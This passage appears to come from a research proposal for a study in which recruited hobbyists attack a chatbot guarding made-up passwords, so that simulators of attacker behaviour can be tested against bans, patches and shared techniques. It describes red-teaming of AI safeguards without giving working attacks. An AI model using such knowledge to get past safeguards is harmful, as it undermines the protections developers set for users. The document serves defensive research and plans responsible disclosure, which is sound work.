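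Worst-case tests are misleading when a safeguard works by changing what attackers do. An attacker with unlimited accounts and patience defeats every ban, so every ban would look useless in a worst-case test, even one that makes nine out of ten hobbyists give up. The same applies to delays, limits on repeated attempts, and detectors that learn from past attacks. To choose between such safeguards, a developer has to know how real attackers behave.

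### A study that could run these tests

One moderately sized experiment could cover all seven tests. Researchers would recruit 480 adult hobbyists, put them in 48 groups of ten, and invite them to attack a chatbot over four weeks. The chatbot would guard harmless secrets, such as made-up passwords. Everyone would receive the same fee, perhaps $100, and keep it even if they stopped after one attempt. They could use AI assistants, as many real attackers do, if they disclosed it.

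The researchers would randomly assign message boards, where members could post techniques, to 24 of the 48 groups. On day 8, they would privately give one random member of every group a working technique. In groups with a board, they could then measure whether that person shares it, who reads the post and how soon others try it. In groups without one, they would measure how often other members find the same technique independently.

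On day 15, the researchers would patch the chatbot against that technique for half the groups of each kind. In the last three days, everyone still taking part would attack five other defences in random order, and their results would provide the human ranking for Kendall's τ.

The simulator's developers would see the first two weeks of data from half the groups. Then they would freeze the program and publish forecasts for the other groups, and for everything that happens after the patch. The simulated attackers would face the same chatbot in groups of ten with the same boards. The simple rules and a few deliberately broken simulators would go through the same tests.

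Members of a group influence one another, so 480 people provide less information than 480 independent people would. If the correlation within groups is 0.1, each set of 240 people provides about as much information as 126 independent people. The study could then reliably detect a difference of about 17 percentage points in the share of people who switch tactics after the patch, but not a difference of 5 points. If people respond strongly to patches, the study could identify a simulator that ignores them, but it couldn't distinguish a good simulator from a slightly better one.

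The researchers would report any technique that also worked on commercial chatbots to the companies concerned, and publish only tactic labels, times and results.

Hobbyists with no account to lose are the easiest attackers to study, but probably not the ones a developer fears most. A company could add some of the missing evidence by applying a real patch or warning to a random half of its suspicious accounts a week before the rest, then comparing the results with a forecast it recorded beforehand.
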